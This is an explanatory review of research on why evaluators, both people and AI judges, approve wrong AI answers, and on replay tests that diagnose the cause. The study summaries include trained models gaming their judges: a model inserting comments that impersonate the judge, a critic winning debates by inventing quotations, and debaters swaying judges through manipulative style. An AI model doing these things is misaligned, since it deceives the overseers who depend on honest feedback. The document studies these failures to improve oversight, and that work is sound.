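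A replay test for this cause gives new evaluators every source they need and no time limit, and tells them which part of the answer to examine. If most of them still approve the answer, the original error probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge, time or attention. To check whether reasoning was the obstacle, another group also gets the missing inference, which here is the child's total dose for the day. In the paracetamol example, nearly everyone would do the sum once told to check the total, so the original mistake would count as a lapse of attention. With a long proof, though, telling evaluators which page to examine may not help them at all.

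### When checking is easier than solving

People can sometimes oversee a more capable system because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring as an example of this difference.

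The advantage shrinks when an answer has no short test. If the answer rests on a long chain of steps, the evaluator has to check them all. An evaluator who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of judging 10 steps without error, but only about a 37% chance of doing so for 100 steps.

An argument can also be correct in every step and still fail because it leaves out a case. For example, a proof might cover positive and negative numbers but omit zero. Checking each step won't reveal the omission, so the evaluator has to think of the missing case, which is part of the work of solving the problem.

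Other flaws are spread over several parts that each look fine alone, like the two sources of paracetamol. Software engineers call these delocalized defects. *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested 50 people on reviewing code. Those with more working memory tended to find more of the delocalized defects, according to the summary in *First Come First Served* (2022).

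Even a judge who finds a flaw may not be able to tell whether the final answer is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, so the judge can't reject an answer just because one step is wrong. The judge then has to derive the answer independently. Checking a solution can even be harder than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite a study in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly faulty programs, even when they could write correct ones for the same problems.

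### What reasoning tests predict

Recchia and colleagues also gave reasoning tests to the 192 people who judged answers with help from GPT-3.5, and compared their test scores with their accuracy after using the model.

| Test | Content | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | Five or six questions about chance and percentages | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 24 short arguments to mark as valid or invalid | 0.15 |
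| Cognitive Reflection Test 2 | Four trick questions | Not significant |
| Lolo | One puzzle about moving blocks on a grid | Not significant |

A correlation of 0.25 means that someone one standard deviation above average in numeracy would be expected to score a quarter of a standard deviation above average in accuracy. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with numeracy, which is about 6%, compared with about 2% for syllogisms. Even these links disappeared in statistical models that also accounted for factors such as whether a person had read arguments for both answers. Some of the largest models, including those meant to predict accuracy, did not produce a usable result.

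A much stronger link could still exist, because each person answered only four questions. Someone who is right 71% of the time in the long run will get all four right about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer about a third of the time. This luck hides real differences between people. To see how much, suppose their long-run accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Real differences would then account for about 17% of the variation in their four-question scores, and the correlation between numeracy and long-run accuracy would be

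0.25 / √0.17 ≈ 0.6.

If the standard deviation were 15 points, the same calculation would give about 0.44. Nobody knows the true standard deviation, so these figures show only how much can go undetected with four questions.

The reasoning tests were also crude. Many of the syllogisms were too easy to separate good reasoners from excellent ones. One example is concluding that Saturn is a celestial body because it is a planet and all planets are celestial bodies. Numeracy and syllogism scores had a correlation of only 0.30, so they can't both be precise measures of one general ability. The participants probably varied less than the general population, because the researchers recruited only people with a strong record on Prolific and replaced those who failed comprehension checks. Because the questions called for specialist facts, good reasoning often could not make up for missing knowledge.

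A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that AI advice can hide differences in ability. 106 people answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers. All the groups averaged 73% or 74%, but the standard deviation was 12 points among the ten and 4 to 6 points in the other groups. Two of the ten beat all 106, and two did worse than 98% of them.

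Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over 48 questions, so the differences among the ten were probably not all luck. The people who saw the AI's answers, however, mostly scored close to the AI. If evaluators end up endorsing whatever the model answered, a better reasoner among them has little effect on the feedback. But ten people is a very small sample, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The best of them may have been good at searching or unusually persistent rather than better at reasoning.

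Evidence from software inspection is mixed too. In *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026) asked 38 master's students to check software requirements against a list of quality criteria, with and without a diagram. Students who scored high on both working memory and mental rotation (the ability to picture an object from another angle) found violations less accurately with the diagram, but were better at explaining the ones they found. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, the same two abilities correlated only weakly and inconsistently with finding defects.

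### Missing errors in school mathematics

People also miss errors in reasoning that is well within their ability. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check step-by-step solutions to school word problems. The students had all taken a mathematics course beyond high school. Each judged ten solutions with no time limit and named the faulty step in any they rejected. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused formula.

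The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four layouts. One was ordinary text. The other three added a summary of the problem and colored the quantities. One of these showed the solution as separate highlighted steps, one as lines of simplified computer code, and one as a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
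|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students made 46% fewer mistakes with the diagram than with ordinary text. They didn't spend longer on each solution, and the small differences in time could be due to chance. The diagram can't have taught them arithmetic, so they were probably already able to catch most of the extra errors they caught. The diagram may have saved them from holding several quantities in mind while reading.

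The students' accuracy is hard to interpret because only one of the ten solutions each student saw was correct. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. For the same reason, the experiment can't reliably show whether a layout made students stricter. But being stricter wouldn't help a student find the faulty step, and students identified the faulty step 19 percentage points more often with the diagram. The students were volunteers with nothing at stake who spent about a minute on each solution, so some misses may reflect a lack of effort.

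A student with a larger working memory might have done as well with plain text as others did with the diagram. But changing the layout is much easier than enlarging anyone's working memory, at least for problems this simple. A diagram may help less when nobody knows in advance how the parts of an argument fit together.

### Judges whose ability can be changed

Researchers can't make a person more intelligent for an experiment, but they can replace an AI judge with a more capable one and keep the task fixed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at judging, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, which the models solved 10 to 30% of the time on average, greater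 solving ability hardly improved judging. In mathematics, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65% (a J of about 0.3), where guessing would give 50%. In the other subjects, judging accuracy did not improve.

The ability of the model being judged also mattered. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The weak models contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. When a strong model overlooked a case early in a solution, the rest of the solution was consistent with that mistake. An evaluator whose ability stays the same may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

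These judges faced ordinary mistakes, but real feedback also trains the model to find whatever the judge will accept. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested judges of different sizes under this pressure by training very small models to solve school word problems. At the start, Wang adjusted each judge to approve 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two trained models, which initially solved 33% of a separate set of problems. The number in each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters.

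| Judge | Wrong answers approved at the start | Wrong answers approved in steps 101–150 | Trained model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 7 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 8 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 7 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The larger Qwen judges approved fewer wrong answers at the start and end of training, and their false approvals took longer to rise. But even the best judge's false approvals roughly tripled, to almost half of all wrong answers. Its feedback kept the trained model from getting worse but did not improve it. Rewarding only correct answers also brought no detectable gain for this very small model, so the judge may not have caused the lack of improvement. For the larger trained model, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, while none of the judges produced a clear gain.

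Size was also a poor guide across model families, since Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges of similar size differed widely. The best judge approved a wrong answer that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31. The judges had to answer yes or no without working anything out, so a judge allowed to do the sum might have caught this error.

Kenton and colleagues varied how much a judge could reason without changing its underlying model. They trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. When they stopped the judge from thinking before it answered and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, the trained model learned to exploit the judge sooner. They then added a critic that attacked each solution and let the solver reply. With this help, the model trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and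 a critic but no reply. Help from other AI systems therefore made up for part of the judge's lost ability, although the weakened judge's critic often won by inventing quotations.

### When the stronger judge does worse

A more capable judge can be worse at a particular task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had an AI write programs to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). In each round, a selection procedure kept the programs that scored best on a set of visible tests and an AI judge's rating. Many programs also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which have a gap between them. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the faulty line, described what the line did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

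In two runs with the larger judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, 4 of 96 did. When Gozel asked each judge to write the program itself, the smaller one succeeded in all three attempts and the larger one succeeded in one. The larger judge's programs contained versions of the same misunderstanding. These results show that a judge's overall ability can be a poor guide to how well it will judge a particular task. They don't show that smaller judges are better in general, because Gozel tested only four tasks, with three attempts per judge on each.

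Asking a judge to solve the problem first can also show whether it lacks an ability or just fails to use it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), AI judges approved 71.9% of wrong answers to school word problems when told to recompute the solution with the proposed answer in view. When they had to commit to their own answer before comparing, they approved only 1.2%. The judges could mostly solve the problems, but they didn't use that ability properly when they could see someone else's answer.

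Committing first helps only if the judge's own solution is right. In Gozel's interval task, it reduced the number of misjudged programs to zero in both runs. In another task, reading durations written as text, it raised the number from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own program was wrong, and comparing others against it led the judge to favor programs with the same mistake. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly found that in ordinary AI judging, judges tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own reasoning.

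A developer could use the same method with people. Some evaluators would try to solve a problem without seeing the model's answer, and others would judge the wrong answer that had fooled the original evaluator. If most people in the first group solve the problem but most in the second approve the wrong answer, the evaluators probably have enough reasoning ability but aren't using it.

### How far the comparison with people reaches

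Experiments on AI judges are an imperfect guide to what would happen if people became more intelligent. A larger language model usually both knows more and reasons better, so its advantage may come from knowledge. Recchia and colleagues raise this problem about a study in which stronger AI judges judged debates better. The stronger judges may have known the answers or understood the text better, rather than evaluated the arguments better. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge is a cleaner comparison because it kept its knowledge and lost only its room to reason.

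AI judges may also fail in different ways from people. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and trained model had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing an AI far more capable than themselves may make different mistakes. Their trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which would probably fool few people. But a person may be misled by an argument that a similar AI would recognize as faulty. The judges also did not learn during these experiments, while human evaluators can compare notes and learn to recognize a trick after seeing it a few times.

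In the AI experiments, raising a judge's ability tends to help when the judge can already almost solve the problem. It helps much less when the problem is far beyond the judge or when the judge has misunderstood the task. The experiments are better evidence for this general pattern than for the size of the effect. People probably follow the same pattern, but nobody has tested this by changing human ability.

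### Which errors a better reasoner would catch

A more intelligent evaluator would plausibly catch more flaws that are spread over many parts, because finding them requires holding several facts in mind at once. For example, a reviewer with a larger working memory might notice that two distant functions in a program make incompatible assumptions. The evidence from people is also most direct here, although the link Baum and colleagues found does not show that increasing someone's working memory would have the same effect.

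Quality enhancement would probably also help evaluators notice missing cases, because they have to think of something that isn't on the page. An evaluator who can't think of the missing case with unlimited time won't necessarily think of it by working faster. For programs, a computer can sometimes find the missing case. Gozel's hidden tests exposed the faulty interval program with the first randomly generated input. There is no comparable test for whether a proposed safety plan has overlooked a way for an AI system to cause harm, so a better reasoner would be more valuable there.

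Long chains of simple steps are a weaker reason to enhance reasoning, because ordinary evaluators can check them with notes, a calculator and enough time, or divide them among several people. Enhancing speed would help one person finish sooner. The school mathematics errors are similar, since the students could do the sums and a clearer layout helped them catch more mistakes.

More intelligence might not correct a misunderstanding of what the task requires. For example, an evaluator who believes that intervals one unit apart count as touching will apply that belief consistently, and a clever one may defend it well. Giving the evaluator an example with the correct result would expose the mistake with almost no effort.

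## Checking whether the evaluator had already made up their mind

Evaluators sometimes settle on a verdict before weighing the evidence. One may approve a chatbot's advice to give a feverish child aspirin because their own parents always used it, and another because the chatbot has so often been right. Both could make this mistake even with the warning about Reye's syndrome in front of them, plenty of time and strong reasoning skills.

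### How a belief becomes a false approval

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favor information that fits what a person already believes and discount information that doesn't. The evaluator who grew up with aspirin might search for whether it reduces fever, find several pages confirming that it does, and stop. The pages are accurate but don't address whether aspirin is safe for children.

*Automation bias*, a common source of deference, is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two ways it causes mistakes. People follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. For example, an evaluator who would normally ask how old the child is might not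 think to ask if the reply doesn't mention age.

The two biases can also combine, because evaluators who already believe the model is usually right may look for facts that fit its answer.

Some trust is reasonable before any checking, because if a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right start at 3 to 1. Suppose an evaluator looks up one fact in the answer and finds it true. Wrong answers also contain many true facts, so say this happens with 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The odds should then rise only to 3 × 0.9/0.8, or about 3.4 to 1. After three such checks, they should be about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. An evaluator who doubles the odds after each confirmed fact will reach 24 to 1, or 96%, on the same evidence.

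### Hiding the model's answer

To detect automation bias, a replay test can compare the verdicts of evaluators who see the model's answer with those of evaluators who don't, as in the test of whether people use their reasoning ability. A third group could see only the model's conclusion, without its explanation, which would help separate deference from the effect of persuasive wording.

The hidden-answer group also shows how many people would have made the same mistake without seeing the AI's answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' errors matched a wrong AI suggestion in 56.9% of cases when the physicians could see it and in 40.4% when it was hidden. The first figure alone would therefore greatly overstate how many errors the AI caused. The 16.5-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

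Alternatively, evaluators can record their own answer before seeing the model's, then decide again. Evaluators who switch from the right answer to the model's wrong one have deferred or been persuaded, while those who started with that wrong answer and kept it already held the mistaken belief or lacked the same fact as the model. If the work has no short answer to withhold, as with a record of an agent's actions, evaluators could write down what a good result must include before they open the record.

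*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Two groups judged 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, and half of the recommendations were misleading. For each scenario, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the recommendation and gave a final answer afterward, while the other saw the recommendation from the start. A panel of seven experts had decided which answers were right.

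| | Own answer first | AI recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Adopted the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer, with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

If adopting a recommendation in full counts as approving it, J (the approval rate for right outputs minus the rate for wrong ones) was about 0.39 for people who answered first and 0.19 for the others. Answering first made people better at telling good advice from bad, with no detectable loss when the advice was good. The procedure also made people commit to an answer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the order or the commitment helped.

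Whether evaluators answer before or after seeing the AI's answer matters less when the AI is rarely wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 US physicians, who scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored close to 90%. The researchers also noticed signs that the answer physicians pasted into the chat influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. Evaluators who record their own answer should therefore keep it from the model.

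### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 UK freelancers who had done well on a smaller version of the task checked GPT-4's answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They did about 20 minutes of online research per question, without using AI, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. The experiment also measured how their confidence changed. Participants gave a probability for each option before reading the model's long answer, after reading it, and again after the research.

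On average, research made people more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. Confidence also rose in the second wave of 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Over the whole procedure, people moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes. But their final accuracy was no better than if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

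Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. In one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated an English sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 translated the English sentence piece by piece, beginning with the words for "At the funeral, I". Participants could look these words up and confirm that they were correct, but both options began with them, so this was no evidence for either.

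Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. In the first wave, people who had it scored 72%, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Across both waves, people with the list moved toward the model's wrong answers as much as the others, but less toward its right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

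Confirmation bias could plausibly explain the rise in confidence, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does. Participants may instead have lacked the knowledge to find or understand specialized evidence against a wrong answer. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to do the same research without seeing the model's answer. The results from the small group who worked without AI can't show which explanation is right.

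Extra time by itself is a poor remedy for this kind of error. If people look mainly for support, they will use another 20 minutes to find more of it. The second wave had permission to go beyond 20 minutes, but few did. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice equally often with and without a ten-second countdown. Making people faster has the same weakness, because someone who reads faster will still collect one-sided evidence.

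*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows how a false belief can produce its own support. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labeled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered.

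The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, because more of the first group got the drug, so the labels looked accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct figure for both was 50. Comparing only the patients who got the drug would have exposed the mistake, so the physicians already had the evidence they needed. Seeing more patients would have helped little unless the physicians changed how they used that evidence.

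A better use of extra time is to look for evidence against the answer. The evaluator of the aspirin reply, for example, could search for reasons not to give a child aspirin. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who read arguments for both options were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects professionals from automation bias. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three other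 physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These differences are averages over all six cases, three of which had no inserted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the faulty advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

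The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone or only missed the benefit of good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording 46 physicians' own answers to questions about skin disease before showing them the AI's. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

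Most of those reversals happened when the physician thought one of the AI's citations supported its answer. Physicians kept their correct answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they saw such support, compared with 23 of the 25 where they didn't. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and the physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer. Some physicians may have been convinced by the answer first and then read the source as agreeing with it.

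Experience partly protects evaluators against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts and more self-confident people followed wrong advice less often. Self-confidence may help less than it appears to, because people who trust their own judgment may also reject good advice.

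### Debate between AIs, with beliefs measured first

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. It analyzed 507 judgments, one per person, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that supersonic aircraft do or do not exist. The researchers kept the numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy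 that argued for one side.

| Format and initial general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 → 66 |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 → 70 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 → 73 |
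| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 → 74 |

The accuracy gap between people who started with correct beliefs and those who started with mistaken ones shows how strongly that initial belief affected their verdicts. Debate narrowed this gap from 42 points to 26, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. Consultancy also raised confidence the most, without making people more accurate. But even after a debate, most people who started with the mistaken general belief chose the wrong specific statement.

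The 92 people in the main debate condition improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Because they started below the 50% expected from guessing, answering at random the second time would also have raised their accuracy, but the way they changed their answers makes that explanation unlikely. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right changed to the wrong one. Still, the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Two other groups read debates in the same format before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

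After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also examined voting by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than simple voting, and the debate added 14 correct groups under both methods. When most members of a group held the mistaken general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

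The topics were unfamiliar to most people, so their beliefs were probably weak. A person who has believed something for 20 years may be harder to persuade. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### Whether intelligence protects

Psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have studied whether more intelligent people are less biased. They use the term *myside bias* for judging evidence in a way that favors one's own opinions. Myside bias overlaps with confirmation bias.

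Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, asked more than 1,400 university students to rate factual claims related to their own lives, such as the harm from smoking. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that smoking is harmful, and other groups with something at stake also favored the claims that suited them. Students with higher cognitive ability showed almost as large a bias as the rest.

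In another of their experiments, American students read about a car that was much more likely than others to kill people in a crash. When it was a German car on American roads, 78% wanted it banned. When it was an American car on German roads, 51% thought Germany should ban it. Again, greater ability did not reduce the difference.

Cognitive ability does protect against some related errors. One is *belief bias*, which is accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might argue that all living things need water and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because a non-living thing could also need water. In Stanovich and West's *Individual Differences in Rational Thought* (1998), students with higher scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, did considerably better on problems like this.

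| Task or tendency | Relation to ability |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is believable | Correlation with SAT score of 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Rating the quality of arguments after instructions to set aside one's own opinion | Correlation with SAT score a little under 0.4 |
| Myside bias, with no warning to avoid it | Close to none |
| Anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls an estimate toward it | Close to none |
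| Bias blind spot, or seeing biases in others more than in oneself | None, or slightly larger in people with higher ability |

Evaluators with a *bias blind spot* don't suspect themselves of bias, so they have little reason to check for it. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people with greater cognitive ability were no less likely to have this blind spot. People without it were also no better at avoiding the biases studied, so awareness alone may not help much.

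Stanovich and West argue that avoiding a bias takes several steps. A person has to know the relevant rule, notice that their first reaction breaks it, and hold that reaction back while working out a better answer. Intelligence helps mostly with the last step. Logic problems come with instructions to ignore whether the conclusion is true, which alerts everyone to the bias. In the car experiment, each student saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to ask whether they would have judged the other car differently.

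Most of this evidence comes from university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which can make correlations look smaller than they are. But similar students showed a substantial correlation on the logic problems, so a narrow range of ability probably doesn't explain why there was almost none for myside bias. A much larger increase in ability might still help, and some people argue that greatly enhanced minds would notice their own biases.

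### When ability might make bias worse

Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed that intelligent people may be better at defending what they already believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), they showed 1,111 Americans results from an invented experiment on a skin cream. In one version, 223 people who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users, but it looks effective because 223 is the largest number. People who scored higher on numeracy were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

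The researchers then presented the same numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People were more likely to interpret the numbers correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among those with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the harder calculation only when they disliked the misleading first impression.

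Later studies disagree about whether numeracy widens the political gap. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) failed to reproduce that result, but Kahan and Peters (2017) then reported reproducing it in a new sample. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, set their methods and analysis in advance and did not find it. The claim that ability makes political bias worse is therefore doubtful, but the failed replications are not evidence that ability removes the bias.

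Political bias may also be the wrong explanation for part of the gap. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out that people with different politics also hold different beliefs about the facts. Someone with good reason to think a policy works should be more skeptical of a single study that finds otherwise. A developer can't tell from a biased-looking verdict alone whether the evaluator was protecting an opinion or sensibly relying on earlier evidence.

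These findings suggest that quality enhancement would help evaluators of AI most when something alerts them to a conflict between their beliefs and the evidence. A more intelligent evaluator told to set aside their family's habits and judge only the medical evidence on aspirin would probably do that better than an ordinary one. Without that instruction, they might approve the reply just as readily. Having evaluators record their own answer before seeing the model's takes little effort and can alert them to a conflict, because a disagreement gives them a specific reason to look again. It won't help when the evaluator and the model share a mistaken belief, so at least one reviewer needs to start from a different view or be assigned to argue against the answer.

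## Checking whether the evaluator was persuaded or deceived

A convincing argument can lead evaluators to the wrong verdict even when they had no prior opinion. If the reply about the feverish child deceives them by citing an invented pediatric guideline, looking up the guideline would reveal that. But if they are persuaded by the reply's warm, assured tone, there may be no false statement to look up.

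Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases and includes deception. A sound argument should change an evaluator's verdict, but openness to argument becomes a problem when arguments for wrong answers sway people about as much as arguments for right ones.

### Removing the argument

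In a replay test for these causes, a control group judges the original reply and other groups judge altered versions of it.

| Version | What fewer false approvals would suggest |
|---|---|
| The advice alone, with no supporting argument | The argument misled people |
| The same claims in flat, hesitant prose | The style persuaded them |
| The same style, without the false claims | The false claims deceived them |

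If most people approve the advice even without the argument, the argument probably didn't cause the mistake, and they may never have heard of Reye's syndrome. When the developer rewrites the original, the new version has to keep every claim so that only the style changes.

The developer also has to remove the arguments from some right answers, because arguments can inform the evaluator as well as pressure them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which the stories were hidden from the judges, judges did much better after hearing an AI consultant than with no help, even though the consultant might be arguing for the wrong answer. Removing the consultant's arguments would have prevented some errors but caused many more.

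### Detective stories with a known culprit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion by showing people altered versions of the same debates. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had instructions to use only facts from the story, which the judges had not read. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless length or technical language. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and picked a culprit.

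| Debate | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 71% |
| First side manipulative | 148 | 67% |
| Second side manipulative | 149 | 50% |

On average, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used it, which is half the difference between the last two rows. But in the first row, the side that spoke first did no better with manipulation than without it. The whole benefit may have gone to the side that spoke second, but 72 judges are too few to be sure.

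The evidence in the story stayed the same, so this effect was mostly persuasion rather than deception. Judges were right about half the time with or without manipulation, because the manipulative side was right as often as it was wrong. The effect persisted even when an opponent could reply to every argument.

The effect may look larger than it would usually be, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulative side and moved none away. But RLHF also selects arguments for their effect on a judge, and does so many more times.

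Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without manipulation, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Judges could have a strong preference for whoever speaks first, or the stories could have differed in difficulty. There were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, one of which may have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Researchers would have to run each story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

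### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, 88 of the 297 judges who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. These 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% right, compared with 51%). The manipulative speaker was right as often as wrong, so distrusting that speaker was as likely to hurt as to help. Some judges may also have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

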